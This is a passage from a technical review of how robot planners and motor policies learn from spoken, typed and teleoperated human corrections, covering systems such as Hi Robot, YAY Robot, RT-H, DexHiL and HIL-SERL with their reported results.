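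The model also receives the labels of earlier skills in the same recording, so that it can write a request for another ingredient that fits a sandwich already containing lettuce and tomato. Shi and colleagues prompted it to write several types of remark, including prohibitions, corrections that depend on the scene, and personal constraints. For a sandwich without cheese, it could invent a user who is lactose intolerant and a robot reply promising to leave out the cheese.

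This makes language data easy to produce, since one recording can support many requests. But the images come from demonstrations in which people tried to do the task properly, without deliberate mistakes or corrections. Real users mostly interrupt when something has gone wrong, and the training images probably show few such moments. The method also depends on the imagined words being a good reason to perform the recorded skill, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge needing some prompt engineering to get suitable examples.

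### Hi Robot's tests

Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running scored instruction accuracy and task progress. Instruction accuracy is the share of the planner's commands that fit both the person's request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement.

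Accuracy can be high while progress is low if the planner gives the right commands but the arm keeps missing. Accuracy also gives every command equal weight. Since the planner produces at least one command a second, a single command to add pickles for someone with an allergy would barely lower the score for a two-minute trial.

The first comparison replaced Hi Robot's planner with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, and kept the same motor policy. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of the most common skill labels to choose from but didn't train it on their data. Hi Robot's instruction accuracy was on average over 40 per cent higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often lost track of what was happening once the robot began to handle objects. It told the robot to pick up another object while the gripper was full, labelled nearly everything a plate or a spoon, and once produced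 the command "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is better evidence for training a planner on the robot's own tasks than for the limits of today's general models.

The second comparison removed the planner and sent the person's words straight to the motor policy. This version didn't react to feedback during a task and tended to revert to the default behaviour in its training data, such as clearing every object from the table. Even when the motor policy was also trained on the imagined remarks, it often cleared everything when someone asked for only the yellowish things. A flat policy produces no commands to score, so the evaluator had to infer the intended actions from the robot's movements, which makes the policy's accuracy figures less certain.

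Hi Robot also did worse when trained without the imagined remarks. Its commands still suited the objects in view, but it ignored remarks such as "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches for people who had ruled them out. To use feedback, the planner therefore needed both the camera image and training examples in which a person's words changed which command was right.

Shi and colleagues had an expert replace the planner and type the commands. They report that the motor policy then performed almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining failures in these tasks came from the choice of command. The expert chose commands they thought the arm was likely to carry out, which an ordinary user could not do.

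Hi Robot's planner gets no direct report of whether the motor policy completed a command. It works from the current images and the person's words, so it can see an empty gripper in the next image, but after three failed grasps the scene may look the same as it did before the first. Shi and colleagues also list the planner's limited knowledge of the motor policy's abilities as a weakness.

### Remembering what happened

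A simple remedy is to keep a list of past commands in the planner's prompt. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, tested this with a newer system from Physical Intelligence and found that it worked much worse than a summary that the planner writes and revises itself. In their version, the planner takes the observation, the goal and its previous summary m, and produces both a command and a new summary m′:

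π_H(l, m′ | o, m, g)

For example, when the robot picks up a bowl, the planner adds a clause saying so to the summary "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter." After the robot has put away three bowls, the planner can replace their separate descriptions with a mention of three bowls in the cabinet. To create training examples, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the sequence of commands from each recording, with each command marked as succeeded or failed, and told it to keep only the information that later steps would need.

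The plain list did worse because of repeated failures. In most demonstrations, "pick up the bowl" occurs once before the next command. When the robot keeps missing, its list fills with that same command, a pattern that is rare in the planner's training data. The summary stays the same until the robot has the bowl. Inner Monologue also kept failed attempts in its prompt, but its worked examples contained repeated failures, so the language model had examples of the pattern to follow.

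Remembering failed attempts can still help the arm try a different grasp next time, so Torne and colleagues gave the motor policy a separate short memory of recent video. In tests on setting out ingredients and cleaning a kitchen, which required up to 15 minutes of memory, the robot needed both the summary and the video to do well. It could get stuck washing the same plate without the video, or fail to close a door it had opened without the summary. Each result comes from ten runs per task or recipe.

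*MemER* (2025) describes a planner similar to Hi Robot's that selects important past images and keeps them in its input as memory. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses text, which the planner updates repeatedly as it works out the state of the task and the next command. Text has an advantage for human feedback because a person could read the summary and correct a false entry such as "I washed the back of the plate". Torne and colleagues didn't test such corrections. They built their summaries from commands and outcomes, so the planner wasn't trained to record a person's remarks. Their system's memory also lasts for only one run, and they leave longer periods to future work.

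### Keeping feedback for the next task

One way to make spoken help last is to train the planner on it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which announces a new VLA, describes a robot asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given only the overall request, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person coached it through each step with commands such as "open the air fryer". After several coached runs, the company trained a planner on the person's commands, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

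The technical paper, also called *π0.7* (2026), reports this experiment for five tasks. The trained planners roughly matched live coaching, and nobody had to teleoperate the robot for more training data. The motor policy could already carry out the steps, even though its robot data included no complete examples of the tasks. Physical Intelligence searched that data and found only two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some related recordings from a public dataset. Coaching depends on the motor policy's ability to carry out the steps it is given, and older models from the same company did very poorly under coaching because they couldn't follow the commands well enough.

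A system can also store corrections as text and retrieve them when they seem relevant. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* describes MEMO, which lets a person stop the robot at any time and explain a mistake. A language model rewrites the remark to remove details specific to the current task, and the software saves it in a searchable database with the action and objects involved. The model also tries to extract a more general lesson. For example, it might turn "you hit the table while you were moving" into an instruction to keep the robot at a safe height above the table.

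*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) argues that general advice like this can help with other actions and objects. The advice could also be applied too widely. A robot that always stays well above the table can't wipe up a spill, so the software has to retrieve the advice when the robot is carrying a cup and leave it out when the robot is wiping. A correction that affects only the current run doesn't carry this risk, because it disappears when the task ends.

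Stored preferences can also go out of date. Liang, Kruk and colleagues, in a paper on Meta's research site, tested how well agents learn a person's preferences from scratch and then adapt when those preferences change, using one benchmark for handling objects and another for online shopping. Their method, PAHF, combines an explicit memory with two channels for human feedback. It learned substantially faster than versions with no memory or only one channel, and adapted quickly when preferences changed.

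## Overriding the command that the planner sends to the motor policy

When a person objects to something Hi Robot is doing, the planner has to turn the remark into a suitable command before the arm responds. YAY Robot, introduced a year earlier in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), sends the person's words straight to the motor policy in place of the planner's command. It also stores the words and later trains the planner on them, so that the robot needs fewer corrections.

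### The override rule

While the robot works alone, its planner issues a command every four seconds, which is about the average length of a skill. To intervene, a person says "stop" (or "pardon", for the polite) and then gives a correction. The rule for choosing the motor policy's command l is:

- l = l_user, the person's words, if the person intervenes
- l = l_H, the command to which the planner gives the highest probability, otherwise

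In both cases the motor policy produces actions from π_L(a | o, l), so a spoken correction works like any other command. Suppose the planner has sent "pick up the sponge" and the gripper is coming down to the right of it. The person says "move to the left", the arm shifts, and the planner takes over again with the gripper in a better position.

A person who overrides the planner's command has to translate their feedback into a command the motor policy has learned. Hi Robot's planner can interpret a remark such as "that's not trash", but an override would send the remark straight to the motor policy, which has never learned to act on it. A small language model converts each command into a list of numbers, with similar phrases getting similar numbers, so the motor policy may handle a new wording of a familiar command.

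### DAgger with sentences as actions

Each override adds a training example to a correction dataset. The example contains the recent camera images and the person's words, but no arm movements. The software also saves images from the two seconds before the intervention, because people take time to react. By the time someone says "move to the left", the gripper may already have closed on nothing, whereas the earlier images show it approaching in the wrong place. Training on those images should teach the planner to give the correction sooner. But some of them may come from before anything had gone wrong, which makes the correction a bad label for them.

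After a round of corrections, Shi and colleagues retrained the planner on the original demonstrations D together with the corrections from every round so far:

π_H^(n+1) = train(π_H^(n), D ∪ D_corr^(1) ∪ … ∪ D_corr^(n))

This is the DAgger loop, moved up one level.

| Part of the loop | DAgger on a motor policy | YAY Robot |
|---|---|---|
| What learns | The motor policy | The planner |
| What the learner outputs | Movements | Commands |
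| What the expert supplies | The right movement | The right command |
| What the next round trains on | All data so far | All data so far |

YAY Robot uses human-gated DAgger, a variant in which the expert decides when to step in and supplies labels only then. Periods when the person says nothing add no data to the correction dataset.

Labelling with sentences takes much less effort than labelling with movements. The robot's two arms have 14 joint positions in total, and its demonstrations record those positions 50 times a second. Labelling four seconds of motion directly would therefore take 4 × 50 × 14 = 2,800 numbers, while a command for the same four seconds takes a few words.

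The planner chooses among commands in its training data. It looks at up to four recent images from each camera, one second apart, and turns them into a list of numbers e. Each command l has its own list e_l. The planner compares them by cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, and converts the results into probabilities:

π_H(l | o) = exp(cos(e, e_l) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(e, e_l′) / τ)

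The sum runs over the available commands l′, and τ is a learned number that controls how strongly the planner favours the best match. Training on a correction moves e closer to the list for what the person said. The planner takes several images because a single image is often ambiguous. For instance, when the robot's scoop is near a food container, "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" can both be reasonable.

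The motor policy stays frozen throughout this process. If it tends to reach too far right for the sponge, it will keep doing so, and the planner can only learn to send "move to the left" when that happens.

### What the motor policy must learn first

A command such as "move to the left" is useful only if the motor policy can already carry it out, so most of the preparation went into demonstrations. The operators said the name of each skill into a microphone and performed it by teleoperation, and speech recognition turned the spoken name into a label. They therefore didn't have to watch hours of video afterwards to mark where each skill began and ended.

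Operators make mistakes too, and their recoveries are useful training examples. But a robot that imitates the whole recording may learn to make the mistake before recovering from it. Shi and colleagues gave the operators two foot pedals, one to press when narrating a new instruction and one when narrating a correction. The software could then remove the segment before each correction, which probably contained the mistake, and keep the recovery.

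Their evidence for this filtering is thin. They compared filtered and unfiltered data using a flat policy, a single network with no planner. Filtering raised the policy's success rate at packing one item into a bag from 10 to 25 per cent, or from two runs in 20 to five. At the other stages they report, the two versions tied or differed by one run, and at one of these stages the unfiltered data did better.

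A robot also gets into situations that a human operator would avoid. The researchers ran early versions of the robot and noted when an operator wanted to give it an instruction, such as to adjust its gripper slightly. They recorded demonstrations of those corrections and added them to the training data. *Yell At Your Robot* emphasises that the robot improves without further teleoperation. This is true of the retraining stage, but people had already used teleoperation to teach the motor policy the corrections they expected to need.

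| | Bag packing | Trail mix | Plate cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,170 | 317 | 265 |
| Labelled skill segments in them | 41,517 | 7,008 | 3,236 |
| Distinct commands | 1,054 | 104 | 33 |
| Rounds of spoken corrections | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Skill segments from corrections | 2,028 | 292 | 348 |

The corrections came to between 4 and 11 per cent of the number of original segments.

### Results on three tasks

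In bag packing, the robot had to put a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag, with about two millimetres of clearance for the tape holder. In the trail mix task, it had to scoop three ingredients into a bag. In plate cleaning, it had to pick up a plate and a sponge and wipe off 12 sticky gummy sweets. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per evaluation and scored each task by stage. In the bag and trail mix tasks, the stage is the number of items or ingredients packed so far, so "3 items" means the robot completed the whole task.

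They report exact rates for the flat policy and for the robot before any corrections. For live corrections and for retraining, they give the gains as ranges across each task's stages. The last two columns below add those ranges to the starting rates, capped at 100 per cent.

| Stage | Flat policy | Planner before corrections | With live corrections | After retraining, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
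| Bag: 1 item | 25% | 65% | 90–100% | 85–100% |
| Bag: 2 items | 0% | 20% | 45–70% | 40–65% |
| Bag: 3 items | 0% | 0% | 25–50% | 20–45% |
| Trail mix: 1 ingredient | 60% | 55% | 85–100% | 70–75% |
| Trail mix: 2 ingredients | 20% | 35% | 65–80% | 50–55% |
| Trail mix: 3 ingredients | 5% | 20% | 50–65% | 35–40% |
| Plate: ready to clean | 80% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Plate: sweets removed | 55% | 60% | 75–85% | 75–85% |

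Live corrections improved success by between 15 and 50 percentage points across the three tasks. The paper's introduction gives this range as "from 15% to 50%", which could easily be misread as a rise in success from 15 to 50 per cent. The project page for *Yell At Your Robot* gives the average gain from retraining as 20 per cent.

The most informative result is for the full bag. The robot never packed all three items before the corrections, but it did so in at least a quarter of the runs when a person spoke to it. The motor policy hadn't changed, so it already had the skills to finish the job, but the planner wasn't using them. Although the planner's training data included corrections, it rarely issued any before retraining. Afterwards, it commanded the robot to open the gripper wider before retrying a grasp, or to "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. In plate cleaning, it sent more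 commands to wipe particular parts of the plate, and the sponge covered more of the surface.

Each run is worth five percentage points, so small differences mean little. The flat policy's lead at the first trail mix stage, 60 per cent to 55, amounts to a single run. The planner's advantage is clearer over the longer tasks, since the flat policy never got two items into the bag.

Shi and colleagues also replaced the planner with a fixed script, the best sequence of commands they had seen in earlier runs. The script scored up to 30 points lower than the planner did before any corrections. A script sends "put the sponge in the bag" on schedule even if the gripper is empty. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, usually made two or three sensible choices from a list of 50 useful commands, then lost track of the scene much as GPT-4o did in Hi Robot's tests. It reported that a sponge lying on the table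 was in the gripper, and told the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. Close-up photographs from a phone didn't help.

The operators who gave the spoken corrections had no background in robotics or computer science, which is encouraging for ordinary use. But operators from this group had also narrated the demonstrations, so they probably had a good idea of which phrases the robot could follow, whereas a new user would have to learn them.

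### How far better commands can take the robot

Shi and colleagues treat a person correcting the robot live as a nearly ideal planner, so they expected that person's results to be an upper limit for any planner using the same motor policy. Even with live corrections, the robot failed to pack the full bag in at least half of its attempts. The retrained planner also came close to the limit, so they conclude that further progress must come from the motor policy, which needs to move more reliably and follow a wider range of commands.

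This argument is strong for the bag and the plate but weaker for the trail mix, where live corrections added 30 to 45 points and retraining only 15 to 20. Better commands could still have helped. Retraining may have added less because the planner had only 292 correction segments to learn from. It may also have added less because a spill can't be undone, so the correction has to come before the mistake. People sometimes saw a spill coming and had the robot change the angle of the scoop or move the bag in time.

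A person correcting the robot live is also an imperfect planner. They usually react to a problem they have seen, have to say "stop" first, and can't be sure which wording the motor policy will follow best. A planner trained on these corrections might do better than the person if it gave the same corrections two seconds earlier. The bag results therefore show that this motor policy often failed even with good commands, but not exactly how well it could have done with the best ones.

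### Teaching the planner by voice from the start

The following year, Physical Intelligence had experts use spoken commands to direct a household robot through whole tasks, instead of stepping in only when it went wrong (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*). The experts chose each command in turn, such as "pick up the plate", and the trained motor policy carried it out. The paper calls this "teleoperating" the robot with language. The recordings became training examples for the planner, which in this system is the same network as the motor policy.

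These recordings are demonstrations of planning. Unlike DAgger corrections, they show situations that result from an expert's commands, so they may not include the ones that the planner's own bad choices would lead to. They do include the motor policy's mistakes, because the real motor policy was moving the arms. If it drops a plate, the expert has to decide what to do next, and the planner gets an example of that decision.

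Black and colleagues tested the robot in mock homes that were absent from its training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. They compared several ways of choosing commands while keeping the same procedure for producing movements. From the paper's account of the results:

| Source of commands | Result |
|---|---|
| Full π0.5 planner | Best |
| No planner when running, but planning examples in training | Second best |
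| Human expert | Below the full planner |
| Planner trained without the experts' spoken commands | Significantly weaker than the full planner |
| GPT-4, with a task description and a list of common commands | Worst |

The spoken commands made up only about 11 per cent of the planning examples from mobile robots, yet leaving them out hurt performance badly. A robot whose planner was trained without them did worse than one that had no planner and sent the person's request directly to the motor level. The robot with the full planner did best, so a planner can help, but a poorly trained one can be worse than none.

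The comparison doesn't show why the spoken commands were so valuable, because removing them also left the planner with fewer examples. Replacing them with the same number of ordinary labelled segments would have separated the effect of the commands from the effect of having more data, but the researchers describe no such test. One plausible explanation is that experts directing a real motor policy tend to choose commands it can carry out, while labels for human demonstrations describe what a person managed to do.

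The human expert's result is relevant to the upper bound in *Yell At Your Robot*. Black and colleagues also included the expert as an upper bound, but the planner did better. They don't explain why. The expert may have been slower than the planner, or may have preferred commands that made sense to a person but worked less well for the robot. Either way, when a robot still fails under human direction, the commands may be at fault as well as the movements.

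The π0.5 planner still made mistakes that a bystander would spot, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away. *Yell At Your Robot*'s method suits such errors, because a person could interrupt with a correction and the planner could then train on it. Black and colleagues didn't collect such corrections, although they suggest future work could explore other ways for people to teach the robot.

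### Coaching since 2025

Physical Intelligence's later coaching experiments, with the sweet potato and the air fryer, used a motor policy that can take a command for the current step from a planner or a person, or run without one. According to the technical paper for *π0.7*, training randomly left out parts of the policy's prompt, including this command. The planner trained on the coaching also receives the list of past commands. YAY Robot's planner received only a few seconds of images, so it could not have used a correction from a minute earlier to decide what to do next.

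*CoachSI* (2026) replaces the human coach with a frozen vision-language model. Before each chunk of actions, the model uses the camera images to select the first unfinished step of the task, which becomes the motor policy's command. The coach never moves the arm. The method then trains the motor policy on the coached runs so that it can do the whole task from the original request, without a coach or a planner. In one example, the robot stalled after the first part of a task when working alone, finished it with the coach, and after training finished it alone in a new scene.

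This coach can give fewer kinds of correction than the people who corrected YAY Robot. It can only choose among the steps of the task, so it can get a stalled robot moving again but cannot give a correction such as "a bit to the left" when the gripper misses. It is useful when the motor policy can do each step but loses track of which one comes next.

Work on the motor policy has tried to widen the range of commands it can follow, a range that *Yell At Your Robot* (YAY Robot) named as a limit on its method. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains motor policies on many styles of command, including pointing to a place in the image, which YAY Robot could not handle. Existing AI models generate the commands from recordings of the robot, so people don't have to narrate the demonstrations in each style.

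## Correcting the motion itself, in words or by hand

YAY Robot needed people to demonstrate and narrate commands such as "move to the left". *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) obtained such commands, which it calls language motions, from recordings that nobody had narrated. Its model outputs a language motion before each action, and a person can replace that language motion with another. Some errors are hard to put into words, such as pressing slightly too hard on a computer part. For those, a person can take over the controls and show the robot what to do.

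### A language motion before every action

RT-H is a single vision-language model with 55 billion parameters that answers two questions at every step. Given the camera image and the task, it first outputs a language motion z, such as "move arm forward". The software then puts z into a second question, and the model outputs the action:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) × π_l(a | o, g, z)

Running the two queries in sequence would double the robot's response time, so the model predicts each language motion one step early and runs both queries at once.

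Unlike Hi Robot's motor policy, π_l also receives the goal g, so the same words can lead to different movements. Given "move arm forward," the gripper tilts a little when the robot is reaching for a napkin, but near a cereal dispenser it dips and turns to avoid a collision. Belkhale and colleagues tried writing one fixed movement for each phrase, but for many phrases no single movement was both safe and efficient.

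Training requires a language motion for every step of every demonstration. People were unreliable at writing these, because they misjudged where one movement ended and the next began, and camera angles misled them about direction. The researchers therefore computed the labels from the robot's own measurements:

1. At each step, take the change in nine quantities: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, two for the wheeled base and one for how far the gripper is open.
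2. Discard changes below a fixed threshold.
3. Turn the remaining changes into words, with the largest first.

If the arm is mostly moving forward while the gripper starts to close, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". Such combinations give more than 2,500 possible labels, roughly 256 of which were actively used in the data. The procedure labelled 100,000 demonstrations without human annotation.

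The wording of the labels helps the model learn. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced each label with an arbitrary number, the robot did much worse. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, so the model can apply what it learns about one to the other.

### Typing a different movement

To correct RT-H, a person presses a key and types a language motion, or uses a shortcut for a common one. The screen can show the motion the model just predicted, which makes it easier to choose a replacement. For example, if the robot starts to close its gripper before it reaches a can, the person can type "move arm forward". The typed words replace the predicted motion, z, in the question about the action. At regular intervals, the software prompts the person to keep the correction, change it or return control to the model.

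The robot could follow language motions that were unusual for its task, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close. It also completed some tasks missing from its training data, such as unstacking cups, after a few well-timed corrections. Belkhale and colleagues report no success rate for these examples.

The researchers kept the images, task and typed motions from successful runs and used them to train only π_h, which predicts the language motion. They saw no need to retrain π_l, because the model had already turned the typed words into movements that worked. But π_h and π_l share the same weights, so training one could disturb the other. To limit this, the researchers mixed the corrections with the original training data. Corrections made up only 4 per cent of the mixture, but the model saw each one about 50 times as often as an ordinary robot example.

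### Typed and teleoperated corrections compared

The main test covered eight tasks, including opening and closing a jar of pistachios, turning a bowl upright and pulling a napkin from a dispenser. Each version of the robot had 10 trials per task. The researchers compared RT-H with RT-2, an earlier Google VLA that outputs actions without a language motion. Operators corrected RT-H by typing and RT-2 by teleoperation with virtual-reality equipment. The researchers collected 30 successful correction episodes per task for each model.

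| Model | What it learned from the corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Language motions | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H | Language motions and the resulting actions | 40% | 49% |
| RT-2 | Teleoperated actions | 25% | 13% |

RT-H succeeded nearly every time when a person typed corrections during the run. The model could therefore produce suitable actions for these tasks when it had the right words, and most of its failures came from choosing the wrong ones.

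Training on the actions as well reduced the benefit, probably because those actions came from the model and weren't always good. In the runs with corrections, the robot sometimes made only tiny movements after gripping the jar's lid. The retrained model produced almost no movement at that point.

Training on language motions alone made the robot worse at one task. It usually managed to grasp a packet of oatmeal, but then kept predicting "close gripper" instead of lifting the packet. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the corrections contained too many examples of that phrase. They could at least identify the problem because the predictions are readable. They suggest adding "move arm up" as another correction.

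The results seem to favour words over teleoperation, but the experiment can't show which is better because the two kinds of correction were used to train different models. RT-2 and RT-H started from different success rates, and each set of corrections came from that model's own mistakes. For this reason, Belkhale and colleagues focus on the change in each model's success rate, but that change may also depend on the model. They didn't train RT-H on teleoperated corrections as well, which would have been a direct test. The version of RT-H trained on actions isn't a substitute, because no person had produced those actions.

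RT-2's decline is also uncertain. It succeeded in about 20 of 80 trials before training and about 10 of 80 afterwards, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for those rates overlap (roughly 17 to 35 per cent and 7 to 22 per cent). It is safer to conclude that one round of 30 teleoperated corrections per task didn't help RT-2 than that it halved the robot's ability.

Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the teleoperated movements differed too much from those RT-2 had learned. A person driving the arm may choose a path or speed that the model would rarely produce. A few such examples could disrupt behaviour that had worked and still not teach a reliable replacement. Typed corrections avoid this problem because the model still generates the movement. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) similarly reports that, for a newer VLA, autonomous runs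 stay much closer to the model's usual actions than teleoperated ones and provide a more effective training signal.

### How detailed a language motion should be

More detailed language motions give the model more guidance about the action, but they are harder to predict. Some invented numbers show how these effects combine, assuming for simplicity that a wrong label always leads to a wrong action.

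| Type of label | Chance of the right label | Chance of a good action given that label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: "move arm" | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Medium: "move arm forward" | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Fine: "move arm forward slowly, tilting down" | 55% | 95% | 52% |

When the model chooses the label, the medium one works best here. If a person always supplied the right label, only the third column would matter and the fine label would be best, provided the person could type it in time.

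Belkhale and colleagues measured part of this effect on recorded demonstrations. On their more varied dataset, the average squared error in the predicted actions was 27.7 for RT-2 and 23.6 for RT-H. When they gave RT-H the correct language motion, the error fell to 17.8. Some of that improvement is inevitable, since the software had computed the correct language motion from the same action the model was predicting.

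They also tested numbers as labels instead of words, sorting the recorded actions into 256 numbered groups of similar movements. This version did slightly worse than RT-H on average but better on the two jar tasks, which were the hardest. They suspect that the groups described precise movements in more detail. But a person watching the robot would be unlikely to know which group number would correct its motion.

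Corrections can name objects as well as directions, as in "grasp the object handle". Belkhale and colleagues expected this to require human labelling or reliable object detection. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a system that accepts such corrections without training on labelled motions. When the robot fails at part of a task, a person can write "grasp the cup from the top", and the system updates a file describing the skill and generates a new policy. The study is designed to test whether corrections for putting a cup on a table also help the robot put a box on a shelf.

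### Errors that are hard to correct in words

RT-H's labels give the direction of a movement but not its speed or force, so "close gripper" covers both a gentle grip and a crushing one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to insert a memory card into a computer's motherboard. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it only partly inserted. They also trained two arms to fit a belt over a pair of pulleys. The arms have to adjust its tension at the right moment or the belt can jam, and a typed instruction would probably arrive too late.

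Robot hands add more ways to fail. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two common errors in a VLA that controlled an arm and a five-fingered hand. The fingers failed to pinch the edge of a paper tissue, or they closed before the wrist had reached the object. "Close the hand later" describes the timing error but doesn't specify when to close the hand or how to coordinate the fingers with the wrist, both of which a teleoperated correction records.

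Some movements are too fast for a person to correct, even by teleoperation. Luo and colleagues trained a robot to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They judged live corrections impractical, so they gave the robot 30 demonstrations to start from and let it improve through practice.

### Training a motor policy on takeovers

DexHiL's takeovers work like YAY Robot's override, but with movements instead of words. When the operator presses a key, their movements control the robot's arm and hand. The operator wears a motion-capture glove and holds a cube with printed markers, which a camera tracks. At takeover, the software records the positions of the cube and the robot's wrist, and the arm then copies only changes in the cube's position. This prevents the arm from lurching towards wherever the operator is holding the cube.

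Fingers are harder to correct because the operator's are unlikely to be in the same position as the robot's when the takeover begins. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call the resulting sudden changes "gesture jumps" and propose a smoother way to take over. Without a smooth takeover, the training data may include a jerk unrelated to the correction.

In DexHiL, when a run included a takeover, Han and colleagues kept only the part from the last takeover to the end of the task, because the earlier movements had led to the problem. YAY Robot could keep images from before an intervention because it paired them with the person's words, whereas DexHiL would have paired them with the robot's own bad actions.

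Han and colleagues also increased the influence of the corrections during training. If corrections make up a share P of the data and should have a share P* of the influence, each correction receives the weight P*/P. They set P* to one half, so if corrections made up 10 per cent of the data, each would have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and every other example would have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

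The starting policy was trained on 30 demonstrations per task. In each of three rounds, the researchers added 10 recordings per task, either corrections or ordinary demonstrations, and retrained the policy. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Training | Pulling out a tissue | Lifting a soft toy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2 | 0 |
| After three rounds of ordinary demonstrations | 15 | 7 |
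| After three rounds of corrections, without extra weight | 16 | 4 |
| After three rounds of corrections, with extra weight | 19 | 13 |

Teleoperated corrections can therefore improve a VLA substantially, but without the extra weight they were no better overall than the same number of ordinary demonstrations. This might help explain RT-2's poor result, since corrections made up only about 4 per cent of its training mixture, but the robots, models and tasks differed too much to be sure. Twenty trials per task is also a small sample.

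Han and colleagues report that the corrections also took less human labour than ordinary demonstrations, at 13 minutes compared with 20. These totals match the combined length of the recordings, at 10 seconds per demonstration and 3 seconds per correction, so they seem to leave out the time the operator spent watching the robot for mistakes.

### Learning from rewards as well as corrections

A policy that imitates corrections also copies the operator's hesitations and mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy through trial and error, using a reward for success. Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL system lets a person interrupt these trials with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper in three dimensions. The software stores the operator's actions and their results, and training favours whichever actions lead to success.

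The system estimates Q(s, a), the reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, training moves this estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the next action and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a success worth 1 has a present value of about 0.61 when it is 50 steps away and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. The policy therefore has a reason to find a faster method than the operator's.

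HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the second holds data from the training runs. The software adds human corrections to both stores but the robot's own actions only to the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two, so the policy keeps training on human examples even after the robot has made thousands of its own attempts. An image classifier labels each attempt as a success or failure.

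Luo and colleagues tested the value of corrections by training versions without them. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Training method | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |

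This is stronger evidence for teleoperated corrections than the RT-H experiment, because it compares the same tasks with and without them. It also shows that the training method matters, since imitation and reinforcement learning used comparable numbers of corrections but only reinforcement learning reached 100 per cent success. Across 12 tasks, HIL-SERL always succeeded and took 5.4 seconds per attempt, while imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds. (On two of those tasks, the imitation policies had only demonstrations to learn from.) Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

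The operators' corrections worked better when they were short and left the robot to explore in between. Long takeovers that ended in success made the system overestimate its expected reward and could make training unstable. HIL-SERL also trained a separate, fairly small policy for each task, so its results don't show that a VLA could learn as much without losing other skills. Researchers still use HIL-SERL as a baseline, for example in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which presents a method designed to learn more from the actions people choose when they intervene.

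Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a large VLA with a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). The robot attempts a task repeatedly, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over by teleoperation. A value function V then learns to estimate how many steps remain before success. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty.

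The software uses these estimates to judge each action by its advantage, which measures whether the robot made more progress than expected:

A = rewards over the next N steps + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Suppose the value function predicts success in 100 steps, so V is −100. Fifty steps later, it predicts success in another 40. The advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, so the robot is 10 steps ahead of the original estimate. If the advantage is above a threshold set for the task, the software adds "Advantage: positive" to that training example. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from both kinds of example, and the software gives it the positive label when the robot performs the task.

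Human corrections always receive the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. This assumes that the expert's actions were good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts' corrections vary in quality. They add that a takeover disrupts the run and does little to improve details such as speed. They consider corrections most useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone.

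In each of two rounds, the robot made 600 attempts to assemble cardboard boxes on its own and 360 with human takeovers. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Because the robot trained on both kinds of attempt, this result doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed.

Other tests used no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts increased the number of items folded per hour by 50 per cent. A stricter test required the robot to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, which the earlier policy often failed to do. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Practice with a reward can therefore fix some motion errors without anyone taking over. It probably works best when the robot already succeeds occasionally, since the dashboard policy that trained without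 corrections never succeeded.

### What correction by hand costs

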